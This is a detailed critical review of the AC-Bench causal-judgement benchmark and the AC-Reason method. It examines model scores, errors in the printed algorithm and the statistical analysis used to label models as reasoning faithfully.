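Zhang and colleagues had four people answer the same 100 AC-Bench questions. The four averaged 65.75%, or 263 correct answers out of 400. The margin of error is at least five percentage points either way, and probably more because only four people took part.

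That figure is harder to interpret than the 69.6%. A person who disagrees with the key on BIG-Bench Hard disagrees with a majority of participants. The keys to the rewritten questions aren't based on such a majority, so when a person disagrees with one, the key may be wrong. Having 25 people answer each rewritten question would show whether the person or the key was wrong, and would probably be the most useful improvement to AC-Bench.

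Finally, the source papers and the BIG-Bench Hard questions and answers have been public for years. *A Critical Review of Causal Reasoning Benchmarks for Large Language Models* (2024) warns that models may do well on existing causal tests by retrieving learned material rather than by causal reasoning. Rewriting the stories makes it harder to recall an answer word for word, but the new stories keep the old structure.

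### Scores for direct answers

Zhang and colleagues tested models from 2023 to early 2025. In the simplest condition, called "vanilla", they gave the models the story and the question and asked for a yes or no. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in that condition for the six models they tested on both BIG-Bench Hard and AC-Bench.

| Model | BIG-Bench Hard, intention | BIG-Bench Hard, causation | AC-Bench |
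|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct | 80.43 | 65.25 | 62.67 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct | 78.26 | 65.96 | 64.87 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.54 | 67.14 | 63.49 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 71.01 | 65.01 | 63.68 |
| GPT-4o | 84.06 | 54.85 | 58.65 |
| GPT-4 | 81.88 | 62.65 | 63.77 |

The questions about intention are much easier for every model. GPT-4o was the best of the six on them and the worst on causation, where it did little better than chance. A single score for BIG-Bench Hard causal judgement therefore hides a large difference between the two kinds of question. DeepSeek-V3 matched the human average without any special method, scoring 69.70% overall, but it got only 67.14% on the questions about causation. Zhang and colleagues don't give separate human scores for the two kinds of question, so these results don't show whether people are also worse at the ones about causation.

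On AC-Bench, direct answers scored between 58.65% (GPT-4o) and 64.87% (Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct). Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is not in the table, scored 60.20%. These scores are low, since always answering yes would score 53.8%. The best model got 709 questions right, 121 more than always answering yes would.

But the best model scored less than one point below the four people's average of 65.75%, well within the margin of error. People may find these questions as hard to answer "correctly" as the models do, and at least part of the reason must be that the answer key is a doubtful standard for some of the questions.

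Zhang and colleagues also write that every model's accuracy on questions about causation is lower on AC-Bench than on BIG-Bench Hard, which they take as evidence that the rewrites are harder. This is true when the models used AC-Reason. When they answered directly, GPT-4's accuracy rose by 1.1 points and GPT-4o's by 3.8, and the average across the six models fell only from 63.5% to 62.9%. GPT-4o, which wrote the new stories, gained the most. That might be a coincidence, but the direct-answer scores don't suggest that the new stories are much harder.

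The small difference is also some evidence that the models had not memorised the answers to the published questions. If they had, they should have done far better on those questions than on rewrites with new names and settings, and they should have scored well above 67%.

The small differences between models on AC-Bench don't justify a ranking. If the 1,093 questions were independent, the margin of error on a score of 63% would be about three points either way. They aren't independent, since GPT-4o wrote nearly six versions of each seed on average. If a model always got all versions of a seed right or all of them wrong, the margin would be about seven points. The true figure is somewhere in between. (Models answer the same questions, which makes comparisons between them somewhat more precise than this.)

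The AC-Bench prompt could also have lowered the scores, because its instructions don't match the answer key. The BIG-Bench Hard questions ask how a typical person would answer. The AC-Bench prompt leaves this out and describes the model as "an expert in the field of token causality and causal judgment" solving a "logic-based" problem. The answer key still reflects what ordinary people think, or what the researchers expect them to think. An expert who is asked whether the black wire caused the short circuit has good reason to say that both it and the red wire did.

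A simple experiment would run the same questions with both instructions. If scores rose when the prompt asked about a typical person, some of the models' errors came from answering the other prompt as it was worded.

### Whether writing out the reasoning helps

Models do better on many tasks when they write out their reasoning before answering. Zhang and colleagues tried two standard ways to prompt this. One adds the sentence "Let's think step by step" to the prompt. The other, taken from *Causal Evaluation of Language Models*, starts the prompt with three solved questions with handwritten reasoning. GPT-4 with these worked examples held the previous record on BIG-Bench Hard causal judgement, at 68.2%.

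The table shows the scores on AC-Bench, with the change from the direct answer in brackets.

| Model | Direct answer | Step by step | Worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct | 62.67 | 61.94 (−0.73) | 62.85 (+0.18) |
| Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct | 64.87 | 62.03 (−2.84) | 62.31 (−2.56) |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.49 | 64.68 (+1.19) | 63.95 (+0.46) |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60.20 | 58.65 (−1.55) | 58.55 (−1.65) |
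| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.68 | 65.42 (+1.74) | 62.67 (−1.01) |
| GPT-4o | 58.65 | 59.38 (+0.73) | 60.66 (+2.01) |
| GPT-4 | 63.77 | 62.49 (−1.28) | 66.51 (+2.74) |

The changes in brackets are recalculated from the scores because two of the differences printed in the May 2025 version are wrong. It lists a gain of 1.28 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet from worked examples, but the score fell by 1.01 points. It also lists DeepSeek-V3's gain from AC-Reason as 2.93 points instead of 4.12.

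Neither step-by-step thinking nor worked examples helped on average. Thinking step by step raised three scores and lowered four, for an average loss of 0.4 points. Worked examples raised four and lowered three, and the average change was almost exactly zero. No score changed by more than three points.

The results on BIG-Bench Hard are just as mixed, and often point the other way for the same model. Thinking step by step lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on the BIG-Bench Hard causation questions by 5.0 points but raised its AC-Bench score by 1.7. It raised GPT-4o's score by 6.4 points on the BIG-Bench Hard questions and only 0.7 on AC-Bench. The most consistent finding is that worked examples raised the two GPT models' scores on both tests, by between 2.0 and 4.7 points. Because one test was developed from the other, this is weaker evidence than two independent confirmations.

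The conditions don't cleanly separate answers with reasoning from answers without it, so the scores don't show that reasoning makes no difference. Zhang and colleagues print one of Claude's "direct" answers in full, and it contains a five-point summary of the story and several paragraphs of argument before the final yes. Claude's scores may therefore compare two slightly different forms of reasoning. Conversely, the step-by-step prompt ends by asking for a yes or no, which may have led some models to answer at once.

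That printed answer also illustrates an error. In the test question, Tom owns a garden and tells his two gardeners, Alex and Benni, to use only one fertiliser, since mixing chemicals can damage plants. Alex puts the fertiliser in a blue can but tells Benni that it is in the green one, which holds a different chemical that Tom had put there long before. Benni uses the green can in good faith, and the plants dry up wherever both chemicals were applied. The question is whether Benni caused the plants to dry out, and the correct answer according to the key is "no".

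Claude answered yes with the direct prompt, the step-by-step prompt and the worked examples. Each time it noted that Benni had been misinformed and had acted unintentionally, the facts that make people reluctant to call Benni the cause. It then applied the but-for test and decided that these facts didn't matter, because the plants would have been fine if Benni had not used the green can. One answer called this the "strict causal perspective".

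Claude seems to have reasoned well about a different question, though Zhang and colleagues regard this as poor reasoning. Claude correctly said that Benni's action was necessary for the damage. It failed to predict that a typical person would not hold Benni responsible, but the prompt had not asked it to.

This may also explain the most surprising scores, those of the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B. With the plain prompt, R1 scored 57.09% on AC-Bench and QwQ-32B scored 54.99%, both below the other seven models. QwQ-32B got 601 questions right, only 13 more than it would have by always answering yes.

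DeepSeek trained R1 from the same base model as DeepSeek-V3, and Alibaba's Qwen team built QwQ-32B on Qwen-2.5-32B. These two reasoning models scored 6.4 and 7.7 points lower, respectively, than DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-2.5-32B. Both gaps are larger than any that prompting produced. If careful thought helped on these questions, one would expect the reasoning models to score higher.

Long reasoning may lead a model to apply the but-for test more reliably, and so to answer yes whenever the event was necessary. Zhang and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 showed a pattern similar to Claude's. A score so close to 53.8% would also fit a model that answers yes to nearly everything. This is still a guess, and testing it would require knowing how many of each model's errors were a yes where the key lists no. Zhang and colleagues instead conclude that the task is inherently complex and that reflection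 helps only when a model has good instructions. They note that both models scored above 67% with AC-Reason.

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *CausalEval*, tested small open models with and without a chain of thought, and found a similarly weak effect on MoCa, Nie and colleagues' collection of 144 stories. With a chain of thought, Mistral-7B's accuracy fell from 55.6% to 53.5% (three fewer correct answers), the larger Mistral-8×7B's rose from 57.6% to 59.0% (two more), and Gemma-2-9B's rose from 57.6% to 63.2% (eight more).

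Chain of thought helped the same two Mistral models far more on CRASS, a set of "what if" questions, raising Mistral-7B from 56.7% to 71.7% and Mistral-8×7B from 58.3% to 71.7%. It makes sense that it helps less on MoCa, where the difficult part is knowing how much weight people give to a broken rule or an innocent mistake, because working through the consequences of a change doesn't provide that knowledge.

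### Scores for newer models

A search in December 2026 found no scores for the leading models of the time on BIG-Bench Hard causal judgement, AC-Bench or the causal task of BIG-Bench Extra Hard. The only recent scores it found were for smaller open models on the Extra Hard task. Wizwand's *Causal Reasoning on BBEH*, a web page that collects benchmark results, lists 50.3% for Qwen3-32B and 54% for Olmo3.1-32B-Instruct, both dated May 2026. GPT-4o had also scored 54% in Kazemi and colleagues' tests.

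The page also lists results for UNICO, a method applied to several small models. Qwen3-8B scores 47% without UNICO and 54.5% with it. Qwen3-4B with UNICO has the highest score on the page, 55.2%. On a 200-question task, that is two or three questions ahead of Olmo3.1-32B-Instruct.

These figures don't show how the strongest models would do. They would presumably make fewer mistakes about who did what in a story and what would have happened otherwise. But the comparison of DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3 suggests that better reasoning may not make a model agree more often with a majority vote, especially when the prompt asks for an expert's opinion.

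## AC-Reason, a method that computes the verdict from separately judged factors

Writing out their reasoning did little to improve models' scores on AC-Bench. In AC-Reason, the model instead answers narrower questions about the story, such as whether an event was necessary or broke a rule, and a short fixed program computes the yes-or-no verdict from those answers.

*HCR-Reasoner*, the October 2025 version of the study by Zhang, Cong and colleagues, bases the method on a two-step account of how people judge causes. People first identify which events belong to the chain that led to the outcome. Morality, normality and intention then influence which of those events they call the cause. Researchers have mostly studied the two steps separately, the first through theories of actual causation and the second through psychology experiments.

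### What the model fills in

In the first stage, the model reads the story and the question, then lists the candidate causes and the outcome. It records whether each event happened and numbers the events in time order, starting from 0 and giving simultaneous events the same number. It also marks which candidate the question is about. If the question names only a person, the model marks everything that person did.

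A sensible list for the factory story has Janet not oiling the machine (0), Kate not oiling it (1) and the machine breaking down (2), with Kate's omission marked as the one in question.

In the second stage, the model judges five factors as true or false for each candidate cause. The table paraphrases the prompt's definitions and applies them to the two omissions.

| Factor | True if | Janet | Kate |
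|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The outcome would have followed even if the other candidate causes had gone differently | No | No |
| Necessity | The outcome would not have happened without the event | Yes | Yes |
| Halpern–Pearl causation | The same, but some other events may stay as they were | Yes | Yes |
| Norm violation | The event breaks a rule, law or moral code, is unusual, or is a malfunction | Yes | No |
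| Intention | Someone knowingly does something that leads to a foreseeable bad outcome | No | Yes |

"Intention" is broader here than in ordinary English. Unlike Janet, who forgot, Kate knew the machine had no oil, could see what might follow and still did nothing. That is enough for intention, even if she didn't want the machine to break.

The third stage is the program, which works only from the list and the marks.

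### How the program reaches a verdict

The rules in *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* form four branches, which together cover every combination of marks.

| Marks on the candidate cause | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Sufficient and necessary | Yes |
| Sufficient but not necessary | Yes if no other such event came earlier. If they all came at once, yes if none of the others is more responsible |
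| Halpern–Pearl cause but not sufficient | Yes if it violated a norm or was intended. Otherwise, yes only if it is more responsible than every other such event |
| Neither sufficient nor a Halpern–Pearl cause | No |

Two cases are easy to judge. An event that was both necessary and sufficient for the outcome is a cause, since there is no competing cause. An event that was neither sufficient nor a Halpern–Pearl cause is not a cause, since it played no part in the outcome.

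If an event was sufficient but not necessary, something else would have produced the outcome without it. The program assumes the earliest such event took effect and preempted the rest. If they happened at the same time, it treats the most responsible one as the cause, or all of them if they are equally responsible.

If an event was a Halpern–Pearl cause but wasn't enough on its own to produce the outcome, the formal theory can't be used to distinguish it from the other contributors, because they may have identical roles in the equations. The program therefore uses the psychologists' findings that people are more likely to call an event a cause if it violated a norm or was an action whose consequences the person acting foresaw.

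Kate's omission falls under this rule. It was a Halpern–Pearl cause and was not sufficient by itself. She also acted knowingly, so the program returns yes without calling the model again. The program also returns yes for Janet's omission, because oiling the machine was her job.

The yes for Kate therefore depends on her having noticed the dry machine, as well as on the but-for test. The rule may still be too broad, since it doesn't limit how many bystanders can qualify. If fifty employees had noticed the dry machine and known how to oil it, the program would count each of their omissions as a cause of the breakdown.

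For the machine with two wires, the rule gives the same answers as most people. Both wires were necessary and neither was sufficient. The red wire violated a norm, so the program returns yes for it. The black wire violated no norm and had no intentions, so its verdict depends on whether it was more responsible than the red one. Because the wires touched the battery at the same moment, the black wire was not more responsible, and the program returns no.

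### Where the program consults the model again

The program queries the model again only to compare responsibility. For simultaneous sufficient events, the prompt tells the model to consider only norms and intentions. For contributing events that were neither abnormal nor intended, it tells the model to consider only their order in time.

Neither prompt specifies how these factors should affect responsibility, and the model treats timing inconsistently in the examples that Zhang and colleagues print. In one, a man steps on a slippery patch, knocks over a lamp and so fractures a water pipe. The model considers his step more responsible than the other events because it came later and was closer to the damage. In another, Zoe and Alice log in half an hour apart, and the model considers Zoe more responsible because she logged in first.

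The story of the two gardeners also depends on this comparison. Claude 3.5 Sonnet called Benni a cause of the dried-up plants with all three ordinary prompts. With AC-Reason, it marks Benni's use of the green can as necessary but not abnormal or intended, and then finds that Alex's mistaken remark about the can was more responsible because it came earlier. The program returns no, which matches the answer key. (It would have returned no even without the remark, because Alex used the blue can at the same time as Benni used the green one.)

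Suppose that Kate had not noticed the dry machine. Her omission would then be neither abnormal nor intended, and the program would have the model compare it with Janet's by time alone. In such stories, the verdict depends on whether the model gives more weight to earlier or later events. If Kate walked past after Janet forgot, a model that gives more weight to later events would make her a cause.

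Breaking a norm can also make an event seem either more or less of a cause. Icard and colleagues found that when either of two events is enough, people see the abnormal one as less of a cause. A model that assumes rule-breakers are always more responsible would therefore lead the program to the wrong verdict in such cases. In one printed example, Billy and Suzy set off a motion detector together, although Billy had orders to stay away. The model judges them equally responsible, which makes Billy a cause. In another, Drew, Kylie and Oliver each buy a coffee, but Drew is the only one who doesn't usually buy one on Tuesdays. Any one of the purchases would have made the shop's day profitable. The model answers no for Drew because he is not *more* responsible than the others, although the prompt asks for a yes if he is *equally or more* responsible.

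### A mistake in the printed algorithm

When several sufficient events happened at different times, one line of the printed algorithm picks the one with the highest order number as the cause. Numbering starts at 0 with the first event, so this is the latest event. That contradicts the accompanying proof and the template for the program's explanations, in which the earliest event is the cause.

The examples fit "earliest". The answer key lists yes for Louie's layup, which has order 0, and no for Sophia's cookies, which have order 1, after the cake. The line as printed would reverse both verdicts.

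The mistake is probably only in the paper. According to the May 2025 version, all the questions that GPT-4o generated agree with the algorithm's verdicts, including the one about Sophia's cookies. That would be impossible if the code picked the latest event. The wording may just be loose, since the explanation about Zoe also says that her login had a "higher temporal order" to mean that the login came first.

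The revised algorithm has a second mistake. When a contributing event violated a norm or was intended, the algorithm adds "yes" to a list that it never uses again, instead of returning "yes". Followed literally, it would answer "no" for Kate.

Even with the corrected rule, the model would have to number events by when they took effect. Suzy and Billy may throw their rocks at the same moment, with Suzy's arriving first. If the model numbers the throws by when they were made, they tie, so neither child is more responsible and the rule wrongly counts Billy's throw as a cause.

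### How accurately models mark the factors

In the first stage, the models correctly identified 94.3% to 96.6% of the candidate causes and 91.4% to 96.1% of the outcomes.

The factors were harder to judge. In the May 2025 version, the models' judgments of norm violation agreed with the annotations 86% to 89% of the time, depending on the model, but their judgments of Halpern–Pearl causation agreed only 64% to 78% of the time.

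Some of those disagreements may come from the annotator's mistakes, as with the Halpern–Pearl labels on Louie's two shots. The intention labels have a similar problem. The definition requires a foreseeable bad outcome, but the annotations mark Louie's shots and Sophia's baking as intended, even though winning $100 and having dessert aren't bad outcomes.

A wrong mark for Halpern–Pearl causation often doesn't change the verdict. If an event is sufficient, the program never reads that mark, so Louie's layup gets the right verdict despite its doubtful label. If an event isn't sufficient, the mark matters only when it differs from the necessity mark. The two can differ when three people vote for a motion that needs two votes, because no single vote is necessary but each is part of a Halpern–Pearl cause. Such cases are probably uncommon in AC-Bench because its stories have so few candidate causes.

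The Halpern–Pearl definition's main achievement was to separate Suzy's throw from Billy's, but AC-Reason does not use it for that. When only the two throws are listed, the definition treats them identically, so the program has to use which came first. Rerunning the program with necessity in place of Halpern–Pearl causation would show how much the formal definition contributes. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness. They say that a language model alone is not enough to identify Halpern–Pearl causes and that the method needs a more formal component.

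The AC-Reason paper also concludes that the factor marks drive overall performance, yet finds no clear correlation between a model's accuracy on the individual steps and its final score. These two findings are compatible if some marks matter much more than others. For example, a model would get two marks wrong and still reach a verdict of yes if it marked Kate as having a duty to oil the machine and as not having noticed the problem.

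### Most of the gain comes from the program

AC-Reason raised the score of every model that Zhang and colleagues tested. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on AC-Bench in four settings. In the two middle settings, the model completes the first stage or the first two stages and then gives the verdict itself.

| Model | Direct answer | After listing events | After marking factors | AC-Reason |
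|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct | 62.67 | 61.67 | 64.59 | 64.78 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct | 64.87 | 64.41 | 67.98 | 67.52 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63.49 | 67.25 | 65.87 | 67.61 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60.20 | 58.19 | 60.84 | 64.96 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 63.68 | 58.83 | 60.93 | 70.54 |
| GPT-4o | 58.65 | 58.28 | 58.46 | 68.07 |
| GPT-4 | 63.77 | 62.31 | 64.32 | 71.82 |
| QwQ-32B | 54.99 | 56.17 | 56.08 | 67.15 |
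| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.09 | 58.28 | 58.92 | 69.72 |

GPT-4 gained 8.05 points, or 88 questions, and had the highest score. The three models that gained the most were DeepSeek-R1, with the largest gain of 12.63 points, QwQ-32B and GPT-4o. These models had the three lowest scores for direct answers, although the poster for *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning* summarises the results as greater gains in stronger models.

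Marking the factors raised the score by only 1.0 point on average across the nine models, and the program added another 6.0. Claude did worse after marking the factors than when it answered directly, then gained 9.6 points when the program gave the verdict. The two Qwen-2.5 models were exceptions, gaining about two and three points from marking the factors and almost nothing more from the program.

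The most informative result is DeepSeek-R1's. It was given the factors and still got only 58.92% right, while the program got 69.72% from the same kind of factor judgments. This fits the suspicion that the reasoning models rely too heavily on the but-for test. When an event was necessary but neither abnormal nor intended, R1 may well answer yes, whereas the program usually requires more.

### Does the theory help, or do the rules fit the key?

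Zhang and colleagues conclude that reasoning guided by theory is highly effective, and that reflection helps reasoning models only when theory guides it. The program's rules for turning factors into the answers in the answer key could also explain the scores, since the models answering by themselves had to guess those rules.

AC-Bench gives good reason to suspect this. GPT-4o generated most of its questions, and the program would answer all of those correctly if it had the annotator's labels.

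With AC-Reason, seven of the nine models also scored higher than the average of the four people who tried AC-Bench. This is odd if the aim is to judge causes as people do, since these models agreed with the answer key more often than people did. A close fit between the program and the key would produce this result, but four people are far too few to support a firm conclusion.

The results on BIG-Bench Hard are better evidence for the theory, because its answer key comes from people's votes and the program wasn't used to check it. The revised version averages ten runs on those questions. On the ones about causation, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 62.48% to 74.61%, and GPT-4o's from 54.89% to 70.50%. The six models gained 7.9 points on average, compared with 5.5 for the same models on AC-Bench. If the program fitted only GPT-4o's copies, the gains should have been larger on AC-Bench.

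Zhang and colleagues also report significance tests for BIG-Bench Hard. AC-Reason beat the three ordinary prompts in all 18 comparisons, and 16 remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But nearly all the p-values are about 0.002, whether the gain was four points or twelve. That is 2/1,024, the smallest value possible if the test pairs ten runs of each method and randomly swaps the labels within each pair. So the tests appear to rule out chance variation between runs on these 187 questions, but they provide little evidence about how the method would do on other questions.

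The questions are also not independent of the rules. The rule that an abnormal contributor counts as a cause comes from experiments like Hitchcock and Knobe's, and their wire story is one of the questions. A program based on the findings of those experiments is expected to predict their results. The program still has to identify the factors in each story, which is useful but different from predicting judgements that nobody has collected yet.

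The experiment also leaves out an important comparison. When models marked the factors and then gave their own verdict, they did not see the program's rules. Given the rules in plain English, they might have done as well as the program, which would suggest that the gain comes from knowing the rules, whether a program or a model applies them. A second useful comparison would replace the theory with a simple classifier trained on half of the human-judged stories to predict the answers from the marks. If the classifier did equally well on the other half, the gain would come mostly from the marks, and the particular theory would add little.

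On the present evidence, the psychological rules probably help predict people's answers, at least for stories like the ones that inspired them. The evidence that Halpern and Pearl's definition helps is much weaker, since the program rarely depends on it. Higher scores don't show that the models became better at judging causes, because in most cases they no longer made the final judgement.

### A related method for news reports

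*Mitigating Causal Bias in LLMs via Potential Outcomes Framework and Actual Causality* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) also combines a language model's answers with a fixed rule. The task is to decide whether one event in a news report caused another. In a report on an earthquake in Iran, for example, the events might be the quake "flattening" seven villages and "killing" ten people. The events are real, and norms have no special role in the answers.

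Their method puts two questions to GPT-3.5-turbo and Qwen2.5-14B, five times each. One asks whether the earlier event caused the later one. The other asks whether the later event would still have happened without the earlier one, with everything that the earlier event did not affect left unchanged. Let P₁ be the share of the ten answers to the first question that assert a causal link, and P₂ the share of answers to the second that say the later event would have happened anyway. The rule is

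causal if P₁ − P₂ > 0.

If seven of ten answers say there is a link and four of ten say the later event would have happened anyway, the difference is 0.3 and the verdict is "causal".

Zhao and colleagues built a test with equal numbers of causal and non-causal pairs of events, in three parts that vary the length of the report, the number of events in it and the distance between the two events. They measured accuracy and bias, which is the gap between a model's accuracy on causal pairs and on non-causal pairs. A model that always answered "causal" would have 50% accuracy and a bias of 100 points. Each cell below gives accuracy, then bias.

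| Method | Report length | Number of events | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 68.3 / 23.8 | 70.9 / 28.0 | 66.3 / 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.3 / 28.3 | 70.1 / 25.9 | 68.0 / 21.0 |
| Vote between the two | 69.1 / 28.7 | 71.1 / 25.7 | 68.2 / 20.6 |
| Zhao and colleagues' method | 72.5 / 11.6 | 76.7 / 12.4 | 72.2 / 15.6 |

GPT-3.5-turbo tended to report causal links that weren't there, while Qwen2.5-14B tended to miss real ones. Combining the two by a simple vote left the bias almost as high as before, so the counterfactual question seems to have helped reduce it, not just the cancelling of opposite errors. In reports with fewer than 20 events, however, the method was more accurate than Qwen2.5-14B alone but also more biased, at 23.9 points compared with 1.0. Asking for a chain of thought did not help either model overall, and made both more likely to miss causal links.

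Zhao and colleagues present P₁ as the probability that the later event happens given the earlier one. But they ask directly whether the earlier event caused the later one, so the method still relies on the kind of causal judgement it was supposed to avoid.

They also use less of Halpern and Pearl's definition than the title suggests. The second question is a but-for test, because any ordinary intervention leaves unchanged whatever the earlier event did not affect. Halpern and Pearl added permission to hold fixed some facts that *would* have changed, such as Billy's rock not hitting the bottle. Suppose a report described a fire that destroyed a house just before a second fire arrived. A model that answered the second question correctly would say that the house would have burned down even without the first fire. That answer would raise P₂ and count against the fire that actually destroyed the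 house.

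## Which models were found to reason faithfully, and what that test measures

For each question, AC-Reason records five marks on the event in question, which can be checked against the annotations, and a verdict, which can be checked against the answer key. Zhang and colleagues used these records to decide which of seven models reason faithfully. In the May 2025 version of their paper, they name Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. In the revised version, *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning*, they name only the Qwen and Claude models. In both versions, they say that GPT-4, which had the highest score, seems to take shortcuts.

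The labels probably reflect differences in the kinds of mistakes the models made. But a short program computed the verdicts from the marks, so the analysis mostly measures how mistakes in the marks affect the verdicts. It provides very little evidence about how GPT-4 or Claude reasons.

### How the analysis works

Suppose a model fails to recognise Kate's omission as a Halpern–Pearl cause but marks everything else about it correctly. The program then outputs no, but the answer in the key is yes. The record for this question has four right marks, one wrong mark and a wrong verdict. With 1,093 such records, one can test whether getting a particular mark right correlates with getting the verdict right.

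A simple comparison could mislead because models tend to make several mistakes in the same story. A confusing story may lead a model to misjudge both necessity and intention, so necessity will look important even if only the judgment of intention affects the verdict. Zhang and colleagues therefore estimate an average treatment effect for each factor, which is how much more often the verdict would be right if the model judged that factor correctly than if it misjudged it, with everything else unchanged.

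They estimate it in two ways. The first is linear regression, which in its usual form would be

C = a + b₁S + b₂N + b₃H + b₄V + b₅I + error.

C is 1 if the verdict is correct and 0 if not. S, N, H, V and I are 1 if the model correctly marked sufficiency, necessity, Halpern–Pearl causation, norm violation and intention, respectively, and 0 if not. If b₂ is 0.2, the verdict is 20 percentage points more likely to be correct when the model marks necessity correctly, among questions with the same values of S, H, V and I.

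The second way is propensity score matching. This method uses the other information about each question to estimate how likely the model was to get the necessity mark right. It then pairs questions where that chance was about the same but the model got the mark right in only one, and compares the verdicts. Unlike regression, matching does not assume that the effects add up, but it needs enough similar pairs, whereas regression uses all the questions.

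Seven models, five factors and two methods make 70 estimates. The revised version plots the average of the two estimates for each factor and crosses out any with a p-value of 0.05 or more. (The p-value is the probability of an estimate at least this far from zero if the factor made no difference.)

A model counts as reasoning faithfully if every factor except necessity contributes to its accuracy. Zhang and colleagues exempt necessity because it is "primarily used for partitioning the reasoning process", meaning that it helps select which of the program's rules applies.

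### Who passes and who doesn't

GPT-4 fails both criteria. Marking necessity correctly raised its chance of a correct verdict by an estimated 0.237 (p = 0.007), while marking Halpern–Pearl causation correctly changed it by −0.030 (p = 0.698). Zhang and colleagues infer that GPT-4 relies heavily on necessity and makes too little use of the Halpern–Pearl definition, so it may be exploiting a shortcut instead of understanding the task.

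This reading has some appeal because the but-for test is easier to apply than Halpern and Pearl's definition and often gives the same answer. A model that always used the but-for test would be taking a shortcut in the ordinary sense.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen-2.5-72B-Instruct pass because their results come close to the expected pattern. The Halpern–Pearl mark seems to be the hardest part of the criterion to meet. The revised version says few of the models recognised its importance, and calls this a common deficiency in how language models understand actual causation.

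The effect of GPT-4o's Halpern–Pearl mark is significant by regression (p = 0.010) but far from significant by matching (p = 0.975). This is probably why the revision leaves GPT-4o out, although Zhang and colleagues don't give a reason. GPT-4o passes on this factor if a significant result from either method is enough, but fails if both are required or if the two p-values are averaged (0.49). The NeurIPS 2025 poster already names only two faithful models, so the change came fairly early.

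Two standard estimators can disagree this much when a factor matters in some stories but not others, or when there are few good matched pairs. The program makes both conditions likely here. Whether GPT-4o "reasons faithfully" shouldn't depend on which estimator one prefers.

### A necessity effect from tossing a coin

A method that uses no language model can produce GPT-4's pattern. In a hypothetical set of 100 questions, each story has two events, either of which was enough for the outcome. The correct answer is yes for the half that ask about the earlier event, like Louie's layup, and no for the half that ask about the later event, like Sophia's cookies.

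A clerk copies every mark from the annotations except one. He tosses a coin to decide whether the event in question was necessary. The correct mark is always "not necessary", because the other event would have been enough. The program then treats the questions as follows.

| Event in question | Clerk's necessity mark | Questions | Program's verdict | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Not necessary (right) | 25 | Yes | 25 |
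| Earlier | Necessary (wrong) | 25 | Yes | 25 |
| Later | Not necessary (right) | 25 | No | 25 |
| Later | Necessary (wrong) | 25 | Yes | 0 |

When the coin gives the right mark, all 50 verdicts are correct. When it gives the wrong one, 25 of 50 are. The estimated effect of necessity is therefore

50/50 − 25/50 = 0.5.

Suppose the clerk tosses a second coin to mark Halpern–Pearl causation. When an event is sufficient, the program doesn't read that mark, so the mark has exactly zero effect. Zhang and colleagues' reasoning would imply that the clerk relies heavily on necessity, ignores the Halpern–Pearl definition and is probably exploiting a shortcut, even though he hasn't read the stories.

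The size of the clerk's necessity effect depends only on the mix of questions. If 24 of the 100 questions asked about the later event and 76 about the earlier one, the effect would be 0.24, almost the same as GPT-4's. A result like GPT-4's can therefore come entirely from the program and the stories, though this example isn't evidence that AC-Bench has this mix or that GPT-4 marks necessity at random.

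The other marks were right in all 100 questions and only the coin varied, so the effect has to come from what the program does with the coin. This holds even though somebody had to understand the stories to produce the marks the clerk copied.

### The program decides which marks can matter

The example works because the program reads the necessity mark only for events marked as sufficient, and the Halpern–Pearl mark only for the others. So the sizes of the two effects depend on how many events a model marks as sufficient and how often a mistake in each group changes the answer.

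This makes the exemption for necessity hard to understand, because selecting a rule also affects the verdict. If a model wrongly marks Sophia's cookies as necessary, it applies the rule for events that are both necessary and sufficient, which gives yes regardless of whether the cake came first. A model that followed the theory perfectly except for occasional mistakes about necessity would therefore show a necessity effect too.

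The outcome in the analysis is also whether the verdict was correct, and a mark can change how the program reaches a verdict without changing whether the verdict is correct. For example, the black wire was a Halpern–Pearl cause of the short circuit. If a model marks it correctly, the program compares responsibility and then returns no, whereas a wrong mark makes the program return no immediately. The correct answer is no, so the verdict is correct either way. Every question like this pulls the estimated effect of the Halpern–Pearl mark towards zero, however well the model applies the definition.

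Doubtful annotations can do more damage. The annotator labelled Louie's layup as sufficient but not as a Halpern–Pearl cause, although under the annotation guidelines a sufficient cause must also be a Halpern–Pearl cause. Two hypothetical models each answer 50 questions like Louie's and 50 like Kate's. In the questions like Kate's, the Halpern–Pearl label decides the verdict, and the correct answer is yes. Both models miss the Halpern–Pearl cause in the same 10 of these, so they get those verdicts wrong. They differ only on the questions like Louie's, where model A agrees with the annotator and model B follows the guidelines.

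| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Halpern–Pearl marks counted as right | 90 | 40 |
| Correct verdicts among those | 90 (100%) | 40 (100%) |
| Halpern–Pearl marks counted as wrong | 10 | 60 |
| Correct verdicts among those | 0 (0%) | 50 (83%) |
| Estimated effect | 1.00 | 0.17 |

Both models give the same 100 verdicts, including in every case where the Halpern–Pearl mark makes a difference. Model B applies the Halpern–Pearl definition more accurately, but on this test it appears to hardly use the definition.

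The criterion also works only if models make mistakes. If a model marked every factor correctly, there would be no wrong marks to compare with the right ones, and no way to estimate effects. If it made only a few mistakes on a factor, the estimate for that factor would be imprecise and might miss the threshold. This could affect the results for norm violation, where the models made relatively few mistakes.

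### Two marks that are almost the same

Every necessary cause is also a Halpern–Pearl cause, so the two labels often agree. They agree for all eight candidate causes whose annotations Zhang and colleagues print: both shots, both desserts, both wires and both valves. Claude also gave the two labels the same value for each of the six events it listed in the story about the gardeners.

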